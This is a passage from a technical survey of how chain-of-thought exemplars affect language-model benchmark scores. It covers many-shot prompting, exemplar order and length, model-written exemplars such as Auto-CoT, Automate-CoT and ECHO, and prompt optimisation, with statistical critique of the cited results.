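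Chain-of-Draft, which limits each step to a few words, scored 64.8 percent on GSM8K without exemplars and hardly improved as exemplars were added. Its exemplars show a format that omits steps the model needs, so adding more of them does not supply those steps.

Huang and colleagues also damaged some exemplars by deleting, repeating or reordering steps and by changing numbers. Ordinary chain of thought lost little accuracy, and the two most compressed styles lost the most. Ordinary chain of thought was again the most stable when the exemplars came from a different kind of test. Sketch-of-Thought, which has the model fill in terse templates, did steadily worse on CommonsenseQA as the prompt included more mathematics exemplars.

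### Up to 128 exemplars

Current models accept prompts long enough to hold hundreds of worked solutions. Earlier studies of many-shot prompts had mostly used classification tasks, where scores rise and order matters less as examples are added. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested whether the same holds for reasoning, using up to 128 exemplars with rationales.

They compared four instruction-tuned models, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, with four reasoning models: QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. The classification tests included BANKING77, which involves sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types. The reasoning tests were GSM8K, several subjects from MATH, and DetectiveQA, which asks about the plots of detective novels.

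With more exemplars, the instruction-tuned models improved steadily on classification, but their scores on reasoning tests were unstable and often fell, even for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The reasoning models generally improved on mathematics. In thinking mode, where the model writes a long chain of thought before its reply, Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose from 66.2 percent with 16 exemplars to 73.1 percent with 128, while the model wrote 24 percent fewer thinking tokens.

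The difference between the two kinds of model has exceptions. In a repeat of the experiment with new exemplars, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1's geometry score, averaged over five orders, rose from 23.6 percent with 16 exemplars to 32.8 percent with 90. Not every reasoning model gained on every test. The table below gives the scores in percent for Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's gpt-5.2. The rows marked "original" keep the exemplars in their original order, and the rows marked "smooth" use an order that Chung and colleagues computed.

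| Test | Model | Order | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | original | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| | | smooth | 65.6 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 73.9 |
| | gpt-5.2 | original | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| | | smooth | 81.2 | 78.1 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | original | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| | | smooth | 85.6 | 87.9 | 87.8 | 90.7 |
| | gpt-5.2 | original | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
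| | | smooth | 89.3 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | original | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| | | smooth | 76.6 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| | gpt-5.2 | original | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| | | smooth | 80.5 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 88.3 |

In the original order, Qwen3-14B's geometry score did not change until the last doubling, and gpt-5.2's did not change at all. Geometry has 479 test questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so Qwen3-14B's 7-point gain is probably real. The DetectiveQA scores are consistent with a test of only 154 questions, which would give a standard error of over 3 points, so Qwen3-14B's fall and gpt-5.2's rise could both be due to chance.

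Chung and colleagues interpret the gains as a sign that, with enough exemplars, the model learns procedures for solving the problems. To test this, they kept every question and answer but replaced all the rationales with the rationale of the first exemplar, so nearly every problem came with the solution to a different one. With 16 exemplars, this made no clear difference. With 128, it lowered the geometry score from 67.0 to 65.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 73.1 to 70.6 percent for Qwen3-14B.

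They take these drops as evidence that the models use the procedures, but the drops amount to 6 and 12 questions, and much of the gain remained with the wrong rationales. Going from 16 to 128 exemplars raised Qwen3-8B's score by 9.4 points with the right rationales and by 8.1 points with the wrong ones. For Qwen3-14B, the gains were 6.9 and 3.6 points. Most of the smaller model's gain, and about half of the larger model's, must therefore come from something other than the match between problem and solution. It may come from the questions and answers themselves, or from the length of the prompt.

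With 128 exemplars, switching off thinking mode lowered Qwen3-14B's geometry score from 73.1 to 65.8 percent. This shows that thinking helps on geometry, but not that a model needs to think to benefit from additional exemplars. Testing that would require comparing the two modes with few exemplars as well.

Choosing exemplars that resemble the test question helped on BANKING77. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, which test reasoning, the most similar exemplars gave lower scores than the least similar ones or an unselected set. One test problem asks for a length in a right triangle with legs of 60 and 80, after a perpendicular divides the longest side. The most similar exemplar also shows right triangles in a diagram, but its solution repeatedly halves a side, which works only for triangles with a 60-degree angle. Mathematics problems that look alike may need different methods, while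 similar customer messages in BANKING77 usually belong to the same category.

### Smooth orders

Chung and colleagues report that, unlike in classification, the order of reasoning exemplars matters more as their number grows. They shuffled each set five times and measured the standard deviation of the scores. In the repeat with new exemplars, the spread was larger with the most exemplars than with 16 for three of the four models:

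| Model and test | 16 | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A standard deviation calculated from five scores is very uncertain. One has to be about 2.5 times another before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of the four models shows such a rise between 16 exemplars and the maximum. If all orders were equally good and their marks had a correlation of 0.5, the spread would be about 0.9 points on number theory and 1.6 on geometry. The spreads of the three Qwen models, averaged over the four prompt lengths, are no larger than this. Only Llama is clearly sensitive to order. This sensitivity largely disappeared when the exemplars contained solutions that Llama itself had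 generated, even though Chung and colleagues had kept only solutions with wrong answers. The spread then stayed below 2 points, and the average score with 16 exemplars rose from 23.6 to 35.6 percent.

To find good orders, they treat a prompt as a path. An embedding model gives each exemplar a point in space, and the order of the exemplars traces a route through these points. Let $s_i$ be the step that leads to exemplar $i$ from the one before it. At exemplar $i$ the route then turns by an angle $\theta_i$, where

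$$\cos\theta_i=\frac{s_i\cdot s_{i+1}}{|s_i|\,|s_{i+1}|}$$

The angle is zero if the route continues straight and 180 degrees if it doubles back. Chung and colleagues hypothesise that a model does better when the total turning is small, just as a reader does better when each chapter of a textbook builds on the last. Across random orders of 128 exemplars, turning and accuracy had a correlation of −0.55. This evidence is suggestive at most, because each exemplar set had only five orders.

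Their method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, changes only the order of the exemplars, not which ones are used. It gives each step from one exemplar to the next a penalty that combines distance with an estimate of turning, because a straight route can still make large jumps. It then looks for a route through all the exemplars with a low total penalty, as in the travelling salesman problem. For 128 exemplars this takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

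The smooth order beat the original in 18 of the 24 comparisons in the first table, and the average gain across all 24 was 1.6 points. The largest gain was 5.4 points, for gpt-5.2 on geometry with 64 exemplars. With 128 exemplars, the gains on the two mathematics tests were all below 1 point, which is odd if order matters most in long prompts.

A second comparison supports the idea more strongly. Using another embedding model, Chung and colleagues built an order that also keeps neighbouring exemplars close together but turns as sharply as possible. The smooth order scored higher in all 16 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average. Order therefore seems to affect even a strong reasoning model. With sixteen geometry exemplars, gpt-5.2 scored 72.7 percent in a poor order and 80.4 percent in a good one. The experiments do not establish how much a tester would gain over a typical random order, since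 the main comparison involves only one original order per set.

### Teaching a rule or eliciting a skill

A score that rises with the number of examples can mean two things. The examples may bring out a skill the model already has, or they may supply information without which nobody could answer. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, separate the two by changing the rules of arithmetic. In their test, "+" might mean multiplication, every result might be 5 too high, or the digits of every number might be reversed. The examples are bare equations that follow the new rule, with no rationales, although most prompts ask the model to reason before answering. Here are some of the scores in percent, averaged over nine kinds of rule:

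| Model | 0 examples | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.9 | 46.9 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |

The 20 percent without examples comes from coincidences, such as 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both being 4. When O'Brien and colleagues removed such questions, no model got more than 0.4 percent right without examples. These scores therefore reflect information that the examples supply, whereas a GSM8K question contains all the information needed to answer it.

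Part of the early rise is due to the scoring. One example fits many rules, and a model that infers a different but valid rule gets no credit. Counting such answers as correct would raise GPT-5's score by up to 59 points with one example, but by almost nothing with 16 or more.

Stating the rule in a sentence usually raised scores more than giving hundreds of examples. With the rule and no examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4 percent and Qwen2.5 72B scored 81.7 percent, far above their scores with 512 examples. Only GPT-5 scored higher with the examples (87.7 percent) than with the rule (83.7 percent). So for most of these models, low scores with 512 examples reflect trouble finding the rule, and testing with examples alone would have underestimated how well the models can apply it. There are exceptions, such as converting results to an unfamiliar number base, which Qwen2.5 72B did correctly only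 43.6 percent of the time even with both the rule and 512 examples.

Another control explains why finding the rule is hard. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the operators with arbitrary letters, so that a problem might read "5 A 4", and Qwen2.5 72B scored 96.4 percent with eight examples. When the usual operators swapped meanings instead, it scored about 29 percent with eight examples and 45 percent with 512. The model can learn a new symbol's meaning from a few examples but has difficulty replacing a familiar one. This fits the theory that exemplars act as evidence about the task, because ordinary arithmetic starts out so probable that overriding it takes a lot of evidence.

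### Exemplars with more steps

Wei and colleagues' arithmetic exemplars are short, and many researchers reused them. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, proposed choosing the problems with the longest solutions instead. They count each line of a solution as one step. From the GSM8K training problems, they took eight whose solutions had the most lines, nine on average, compared with 3.4 for Wei and colleagues' exemplars and 2.8 for eight random training problems. The scores in percent under greedy decoding were:

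| Model | Exemplars | GSM8K | MultiArith | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Wei and colleagues' | 48.1 | 90.8 | 30.1 |
| | random | 49.7 | 89.5 | 34.8 |
| | most steps | 55.4 | 94.2 | 36.0 |
| Codex | Wei and colleagues' | 61.0 | 95.8 | 29.3 |
| | random | 60.4 | 97.3 | 40.5 |
| | most steps | 66.6 | 95.8 | 47.3 |

The headline gain of 18 points, for Codex on MathQA, came mostly from changing the source of the exemplars. Wei and colleagues' exemplars do not come from MathQA, another collection of word problems. Replacing them with random exemplars from MathQA gained 11 points, and the additional steps contributed about 7. On GSM8K, the longer exemplars added about 6 points over random ones for both models. Two much smaller models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, gained almost nothing.

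Exemplars with more steps also make the prompt longer, so Fu and colleagues compared prompts with the same total number of steps. With 72 steps in total on GSM8K, a prompt with 24 three-step exemplars scored 51 percent and one with eight nine-step exemplars scored 58.5 percent. The corresponding scores on MathQA were 37.5 and 42.5 percent, so a few long solutions worked better than many short ones on both benchmarks.

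Another control used the eight exemplars with the most characters. On GSM8K, this prompt was one and a half times as long as the prompt with the most steps but had 59 steps instead of 72. It scored 57 percent, 1.5 points lower. Fu and colleagues conclude that the number of steps matters more than length, but all these controls used 200 validation questions, so the GSM8K difference is only three questions. The difference was much larger on MathQA, where the longest prompt scored 31 percent and the prompt with the most steps scored 42.5 percent.

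They also applied the idea to voting, sampling 50 replies to each question and counting only those with the most steps, typically 30 to 40 of them. Compared with counting all 50, this raised the GSM8K score from 71.5 to 72.6 percent for text-davinci-002 and from 82.6 to 82.9 percent for Codex, which is within the noise. Counting only the shortest replies lowered the validation score. The exemplars mattered far more than the voting rule. Under ordinary voting, exemplars with the most steps still scored 7.5 and 8 points higher than Wei and colleagues' on the two models. By contrast, the advantage from Ye and Durrett's choice of wording mostly disappeared with 40 samples.

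Shum and colleagues tried the same idea on Codex and got a different result. They drew eight exemplars at random from those with nine steps, and accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly. Sorting the questions by the number of steps they require shows why:

| Steps required | Questions | Wei and colleagues' exemplars (%) | Nine-step exemplars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 326 | 82.5 | 69.6 |
| 3 | 370 | 71.6 | 62.7 |
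| 4 | 298 | 53.4 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 174 | 47.7 | 56.3 |
| 6 | 88 | 29.5 | 44.3 |
| 7 or more | 63 | 20.6 | 34.9 |
| All | 1,319 | 61.8 | 59.4 |

The long exemplars gained 44 correct answers on questions with four or more steps and lost 75 on those with fewer steps. Shum and colleagues suspect that the losses come from a mismatch between the length of the exemplars and the length the question needs. A mixed set chosen by their automatic search did about as well as the short exemplars on easy questions and reached 68.2 percent overall. The search also selected for accuracy, so this result does not prove that mixing lengths helped.

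Fu and colleagues are inconsistent on the same point. A caption in their paper describes the pattern that Shum and colleagues found on GSM8K, but they write in the main text that long exemplars help most on easier questions and only match short ones on hard questions. The overall results also conflict. On the same model and test, long exemplars raised the score by 5.6 points in one paper and lowered it by 2.4 in the other. The two teams used different long problems and may have formatted them differently. Formatting could plausibly explain the conflict, because changing "Q:" to "Question:" alone raised Fu and colleagues' validation score from 54 to 58 percent.

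If the pattern in the table is right, the best exemplar length depends on the mix of questions. On a version of GSM8K without the two- and three-step questions, the nine-step exemplars would have scored best, by 7 points. Short exemplars would therefore be most likely to understate a model's ability on the hardest questions, which are often the focus of a capability test.

### The cost of longer prompts

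GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, which is one reason early prompts contained about eight exemplars. The Qwen models in Chung and colleagues' experiments accept up to 131,000 tokens, but exemplars with rationales fill that space quickly. A worked geometry solution can be 30 times as long as a classified message from BANKING77, so a prompt that could hold thousands of these messages holds at most a few hundred worked solutions.

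The prompt for each test question also has to include the exemplars. For GSM8K, Shum and colleagues assume about 750 tokens of prompt and 150 of reply, which would cost about 0.14 cents per question at the 2023 prices they give for gpt-3.5-turbo. With 128 exemplars of the same size, the prompt would grow to about 12,000 tokens and the price to 1.8 cents, 13 times as much. Prices have changed since, and many providers now charge less when a prompt starts with text they have recently processed, which lowers the price if every question uses the same exemplars in the same order.

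Because the prompt makes up much of the cost, the total can rise much more slowly than the number of replies. In 2022, Fu and colleagues paid 6 to 8 dollars for one reply to each of 200 questions and 12 to 24 dollars for 50 replies to each. A tester with a fixed budget may therefore get more from a vote over many replies than from a much longer prompt.

Long prompts can also lower the score. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights improved up to 128 examples and then dropped sharply, and the smallest Qwen model fell from 8.0 percent with 64 examples to 1.8 percent with 512. More capable models can also decline. When Chung and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B solutions written by the larger Qwen3-14B, its number-theory score rose from 86.3 percent with 16 exemplars to 89.6 percent with 32, then fell to 81.2 percent with 128. Testing only the longest prompt would have understated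 what the model can score by more than 8 points.

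## Exemplars written by the model itself

Writing exemplars by hand takes effort, and a new kind of test usually needs new ones. A model can save that work by writing its own. When prompted with "Let's think step by step", text-davinci-002 writes a rationale that ends in the right answer on 78.7 percent of MultiArith questions, and a tester can paste such rationales into the prompt as exemplars. These exemplars contain nothing the model could not have produced itself, but they can still help, because much of their effect comes from prompting the model to reason and showing it where to stop and how to lay out the answer. The other 21.3 percent of rationales end in wrong answers, and the tester risks using some of them as exemplars.

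### How a model copies its own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues first chose questions by their similarity to the test question. For each MultiArith question, they found the eight most similar other questions in the test set, had text-davinci-002 write the rationales, and used the results as exemplars. The model scored 82.8 percent this way and 86.2 percent with eight random questions.

They suspected that similar questions lead the model into the same errors, and checked this on the 128 questions it had got wrong with the instruction alone. It still failed on 60 of them (46.9 percent) with similar exemplars, but on only 33 (25.8 percent) with random ones. The overall scores correspond to about 103 errors in 600 questions with similar exemplars and 83 with random ones. So on the 472 questions the model had already solved, it made about 43 errors with similar exemplars and 50 with random ones.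 Similar exemplars did worse than random ones only on questions the model had got wrong before, as one would expect if it was copying its mistakes.

One test question shows the model copying a mistake from its exemplars. A chef has to cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8, and needs 9 minutes for each. How long will the rest take? The retrieved exemplars were also about a chef and potatoes, and the model had calculated the time for all the potatoes in them instead of the remaining ones. It repeated the mistake on the test question, adding 8 × 9 and 7 × 9 to get 135 minutes. With random exemplars, it multiplied the 7 remaining potatoes by 9 and correctly answered 63.

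The random exemplars in this example were no more accurate. One is the restaurant problem that ends in 43 dollars instead of 35. Another divides 79 − 44 pictures among 5 albums and gets 15 per album. Zhang and colleagues mark it as correct, although the answer is 7. These mistakes did no harm here, presumably because they are unrelated to cooking "the rest".

The model's mistakes also tend to fall on similar questions. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 600 questions into eight groups by similarity and found that the model had failed on 52.3 percent of one group, compared with 21.3 percent overall. A test question from that group would often get several flawed exemplars.

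Choosing similar questions did no harm when people had written the rationales. With annotated solutions from the training data, the model scored 48.0 percent on GSM8K using similar questions and 47.6 percent using random ones. On AQuA the scores were 39.7 and 36.2 percent, a difference of only nine questions. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the tests differed as well as the rationales.

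### The Auto-CoT algorithm

Zhang and colleagues designed Auto-CoT to spread the exemplars over different kinds of question. It needs the questions of a test but not the answers:

1. Turn each question into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives sentences of similar meaning similar vectors.
2. Divide the vectors into $k$ clusters by k-means, which repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its members.
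3. In each cluster, take the question nearest the centre and have the model write a rationale after "Let's think step by step."
4. Keep the result if the question has at most 60 tokens and the rationale at most five steps, counted by line breaks. Otherwise, try the next nearest question.
5. Put the $k$ resulting exemplars before every test question.

For arithmetic tests with numerical answers, the answer must also appear in the rationale. This guards against exemplars whose answer doesn't follow from their reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues produced such exemplars by shuffling the answers, the MultiArith score fell to 17.0 percent.

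The filters work by favouring easy questions. Auto-CoT needs 69 exemplars across the ten tests. Averaged over three runs, about 11 were wrong with the filters and 27 without. On last-letter concatenation, the filters reduced the errors from three in four exemplars to none. On StrategyQA they made no difference, and more than two of the six exemplars were wrong either way.

Choosing questions near the centre of a cluster seems to help too. In a comparison on MultiArith that used only correct exemplars, the questions nearest the centre gave 93.7 percent accuracy, random members of each cluster 89.2 percent, and the furthest questions 88.7 percent.

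The scores for text-davinci-002, in percent, were:

| Test | Instruction alone | Handwritten exemplars | Auto-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 78.7 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 40.7 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| AddSub | 74.7 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| AQuA | 33.5 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| SingleEq | 78.7 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| SVAMP | 63.7 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.6 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
| StrategyQA | 54.8 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
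| Last letters | 57.6 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Coin flip | 91.4 | 97.2 | 99.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Auto-CoT matches or exceeds handwritten exemplars. Their table supports the claim that it matches them, since eight of the ten differences are 1 point or less. In Kojima and colleagues' own run, the same handwritten exemplars scored slightly above Auto-CoT on both MultiArith and GSM8K. The handwritten set was also shared across five of the six arithmetic tests, while Auto-CoT made a new set for each. On Codex, Auto-CoT scored 3.6 points lower than handwritten exemplars on MultiArith, but 3.4 higher on GSM8K and 7.3 higher on AddSub.

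Matching human-written exemplars is still a considerable result. Those exemplars added 13 points on MultiArith and 6 on GSM8K over the instruction alone, and the model's own exemplars provided most of that gain without a person writing any reasoning. In these cases, the exemplars are unlikely to have taught the model a method it lacked.

### How many of the exemplars are correct?

The Auto-CoT paper's argument for diversity contains a probability error. Zhang and colleagues write that if all wrong rationales fall in a single one of the eight clusters, taking one question from each cluster should give a better than 7/8 (87.5 percent) chance that all eight exemplars are correct.

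The premise guarantees something else, namely that at least seven of the eight exemplars are correct. Whether all eight are depends on the question drawn from the bad cluster. If $e$ is the error rate in that cluster, the probability is

$$P(\text{all eight correct})=1^7\times(1-e)=1-e$$

At the measured rate of 52.3 percent, this comes to about 48 percent. The 87.5 percent figure is the smallest possible share of correct exemplars in a set, not the chance that every exemplar in the set is correct.

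The filters do better than a random draw. Three runs with filters produced one wrong exemplar in total on MultiArith and five on GSM8K. In one of the GSM8K errors that the paper prints, a shop has 100 customers on the first day, 50 more than that on the second, and 500 in total over the three days. The rationale gives 500 as the number on the third day, but the correct answer is 250.

When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of wrong exemplars on MultiArith, Auto-CoT's accuracy did not fall significantly even when half of them were wrong. A comparison method that drew its exemplars from the test question's own cluster lost more accuracy. Shuffling the answers had done far more harm, probably because it broke the link between reasoning and answer, which a wrong rationale written by the model usually keeps.

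### Drawing exemplars from the test

Auto-CoT takes its questions from the same test used to measure the model. It doesn't use the correct answers, so this is a much milder problem than training on the test, but it affects what the score means.

The algorithm uses the same exemplars for the whole test, and some of them are test questions with an answer attached. When the model reaches one of those questions, it can copy its earlier answer from the prompt. This can happen on at most 8 of the 600 MultiArith questions, or 1.3 percentage points. The real effect must be far smaller, because the model would probably have answered seven of the eight correctly anyway.

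It matters more that the exemplars reflect the makeup of the test. Clustering the test questions shows which kinds occur, and the prompt then covers each kind. Wei and colleagues' handwritten exemplars had no such advantage, and a user whose questions arrive one at a time wouldn't have it either. A score obtained this way measures what the model can do when the prompt suits the test. That may be what a capability evaluation is meant to measure, but the score isn't comparable with one from a fixed prompt.

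Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of Auto-CoT that uses only earlier questions. MultiArith questions arrived in batches of 30. The model answered the first batch with the instruction alone, and for each later batch, Auto-CoT built exemplars from the questions and rationales collected so far. From the second batch onward, accuracy was comparable to accuracy with handwritten exemplars. So the method can work without advance knowledge of the test, at least when all the questions are of a similar kind. A tester who has other questions of the same kind can avoid the issue by drawing exemplars from those.

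### Generating, filtering and selecting

If correct answers are available for some questions outside the test, a program can use them to check the model's rationales, as Shum and colleagues do in a method called Automate-CoT. It starts with a few handwritten exemplars and has the model write one rationale for each of many training questions. It keeps only the rationales that reach the correct answer, until it has a pool of 100. It then searches the pool for a good combination of four to eight.

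There are too many combinations to try them all. The usual way to improve adjustable values is to follow the gradient of the error back through the network, but this requires access to the model's internals, and OpenAI offered only the output text and some token probabilities. Shum and colleagues therefore used a policy-gradient estimate, a reinforcement learning technique that requires only the results of trials.

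Each position $i$ in the prompt gets a list of probabilities $p_i$, one for every candidate in the pool. The program draws $I$ complete prompts according to these probabilities and runs them on training questions. For each prompt $k$ it computes a loss $L_k$, which is small if the model gave the correct answer a high probability. It then estimates

$$g_i=\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\big(L_k-\bar L\big)\,\nabla_{p_i}\log p_i\big(t_i^{(k)}\big)$$

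where $\bar L$ is the average loss and $t_i^{(k)}$ is the candidate that prompt $k$ had in position $i$. Finally it subtracts a small multiple of $g_i$ from $p_i$ and adjusts the result so that the probabilities remain valid and add up to 1.

A candidate becomes more likely if the prompts containing it did better than average, and less likely if they did worse. As an invented example, suppose a position has four candidates, each with a probability of 0.25, and the program draws two prompts. The prompt with candidate A has a loss of 0.4 and the prompt with candidate B has a loss of 0.8, so they are 0.2 below and above the average. The gradient of the log probability is 1/0.25, or 4, so $g$ is −0.8 for A and +0.8 for B. With a step size of 0.1, A's probability rises to 0.33 and B's falls to 0.17. A's rise may be due to good exemplars elsewhere in the same prompt, but this effect should average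 out over many draws.

Shum and colleagues used 100 training questions for this and another 100 to pick the final combination. On Codex (code-davinci-002), the GSM8K score rose from 63.1 percent with handwritten exemplars to 67.6 percent, and the average over eleven tests rose from 74.2 to 76.9 percent. On text-davinci-002, GSM8K rose from 46.9 to 49.7 percent. The GSM8K gain on Codex is too large to be noise, and three different random training sets gave 67.3 to 67.9 percent. There was still a gain when answers were chosen by a vote over 40 samples (82.4 percent compared with 78.0), unlike with Ye and Durrett's chosen wordings.

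The search accounts for only part of the improvement over handwritten exemplars. On GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, exemplars drawn at random from the filtered pool also beat the handwritten ones on average, though their scores varied a lot between draws. The search did no better than handwritten exemplars with a pool of ten, but it improved as the pool grew to 150. Fu and colleagues had reached 66.6 percent on the same model and test without a search, by using the training problems with the longest solutions.

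Automate-CoT also works without the initial handwritten exemplars. When "Let's think step by step" produced the rationales instead, text-davinci-002 scored 49.1 percent on GSM8K, about the same as the 49.7 percent it scored with the full method. Auto-CoT, which uses no correct answers, had scored 47.9 percent with that model, so the labels and search in Automate-CoT added at most 2 points.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

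Shum and colleagues justify their filter by assuming that a model must reason correctly to get the correct answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found the reasoning sound in nearly all of them, which supports the assumption for numerical answers. The assumption fails when the answer is easy to guess. For example, if a coin starts heads up and two of four people flip it, it ends heads up. A model that overlooks both flips reaches the same answer, and the filter keeps its rationale.

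A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the answer format. Suppose a model reasons soundly on half the questions and answers all of those correctly, but does no better than guessing on the other half.

| Answer format | Chance that a guess is right | Share of kept rationales that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 33% |
| Five options | 20% | 17% |
| A number | 2% | 2% |

So on a yes-or-no test, a filtered pool could be one-third flawed even though every answer in it is right.

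Filtering by answers also removes the questions that the model cannot yet solve, so the remaining pool contains few exemplars for the kinds of problem on which the model performs worst. People can write those exemplars, and one way to choose the questions is to look for ones on which the model is uncertain.

### Rewriting exemplars to agree with each other

Auto-CoT's diverse exemplars also differ in style, because the model writes each rationale without seeing the others. *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (Jin and Lu, 2024) proposed a method, ECHO, to make them more uniform. ECHO begins like Auto-CoT, then takes one exemplar at a time, deletes its rationale, and has the model write a new one with all the other exemplars in the prompt. After one round, most rationales open with similar phrases, such as "First, we need to find".

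On the ten tests that Zhang and colleagues had used, GPT-3.5 averaged 71.3 percent with the instruction alone, 79.2 with Auto-CoT, 80.9 with handwritten exemplars and 82.0 with ECHO. The ECHO result used four rounds and as many exemplars in the rewriting stage as the prompt could hold. Jin and Lu chose four rounds by comparing the test scores of several settings, which biases the chosen setting's score upward. In what they describe as their primary setting, with one round and no additional exemplars, ECHO scored 80.9 percent, the same as the handwritten exemplars.

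More rounds eventually made the exemplars worse. After 32 rounds, the model was packing several steps into one long equation, and scores had fallen. The process uses no correct answers, so nothing stops such a pattern from spreading through the set.

Jin and Lu also repeated the comparison of similar and diverse questions on arithmetic tests. They report that ECHO, unlike Auto-CoT, benefited from exemplars closer to the test question, although random selection did best with one round of rewriting. Rewriting may repair some of the errors that made similar exemplars risky, but it doesn't repair all of them. On AQuA, two of ECHO's four exemplars still had wrong answers. The model scored 59.1 percent with these four, compared with 56.7 percent with four correct handwritten ones. Jin and Lu call this a significant improvement, but the difference is six questions out of 254, which shows at most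 that the two errors did little harm.

Accuracy with self-written exemplars depends on how well they suit the test. When Jin and Lu mixed 500 GSM8K questions with 500 from StrategyQA and drew one set of exemplars from the mixture, accuracy fell from 78.1 to 74.2 percent on GSM8K and from 59.7 to 58.0 percent on StrategyQA.

Self-written exemplars showed a different limit on the coin-flip task with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. The model scored 97.0 percent with handwritten exemplars, which count the flips and check whether the number is even. Its own exemplars tracked the coin from person to person, which it does less reliably, and it scored 73.8 percent with ECHO and 71.4 percent with Auto-CoT. A model tends to write down the method it would have used anyway. If a person knows a better method, testing with only self-written exemplars will underestimate the model, in this case by more than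 20 points.

A stronger model can also write the rationales. In *Autoreason*, Sevinc and Gumus (2024) had GPT-4 break each question into explicit steps, which the weaker GPT-3.5 then used to produce the answer. Accuracy rose, especially on StrategyQA. But GPT-4 read each test question, so the score partly measures GPT-4's ability.

### Writing an example and reading one

In newer models, stored exemplars often add little. On GSM8K, Jin and Lu found that GPT-4o scored 92.3 percent with the instruction alone, 92.4 with ECHO, 91.9 with Auto-CoT and 90.9 with handwritten exemplars. Where exemplars do help, model-written rationales can still work better than human-written ones. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), they did so for most models, with both 3 and 10 exemplars.

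Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, argue that a model benefits from making up an example rather than from having one in its prompt. They compared three conditions, mostly without step-by-step reasoning on the test question: the model answered directly, wrote a related problem with its answer before solving the test question in the same reply, or was given such a self-written problem in its prompt. GPT-4.1 scored 48.8, 57.9 and 49.1 percent on GSM8K, respectively, so nearly all the gain disappeared when the example was already in the prompt.

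Their controls point to a simpler explanation for much of this. The scores are for GPT-4o on MATH, in percent:

| Before answering, the model | Score |
|---|---|
| writes nothing | 33.3 |
| reads a stored example | 32.6 |
| reads a stored example and copies it out | 35.9 |
| makes up its own example | 37.9 |

Copying an example involves no invention, but it accounted for over 60 percent of the difference between reading an example and inventing one, and about 70 percent on Gemini 1.5 Flash. A model that must answer without reasoning gains computation from almost any text it writes first, as Greenblatt found with filler text, and relevant text probably helps more. This would also explain why the effect shrinks when the model is allowed to reason. With chain of thought, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.4 percent on MATH without an example, 76.6 percent when it invented one and 72.9 percent when it read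 one. Gemini 1.5 Flash's three scores were within a point of each other.

### Automatic prompt optimisation

Auto-CoT and Automate-CoT are early cases of automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program searches for the prompt $P$ that scores best on a set of validation questions with known answers:

$$P^*=\arg\max_{P}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V} s\big(d(M,P,x),\,y\big)$$

Here $V$ is the validation set and the other symbols are as in the accuracy formula, with $P$ in place of the exemplar set $E$. Most later methods search for better instructions instead of better exemplars. A second language model proposes new instructions, for example by paraphrasing the best ones so far or by criticising the current one based on the questions the first model got wrong with it.

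Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, compared optimising instructions with optimising exemplars on more than 20 tasks, mainly using Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini models. Every instruction search runs the model on validation questions and records which replies are right, so it produces exemplars as a by-product. They kept the correct replies, tried random combinations of them as exemplars, and chose the combination with the highest validation accuracy. With the plain instruction "Let's think step by step", these exemplars beat elaborately optimised instructions with random exemplars. Optimising both worked best. They also found that some optimised instructions had come to contain worked examples, which contributed more than the rest of the text. They held back 80 percent of each task's questions for the final test, so selection doesn't inflate the results.

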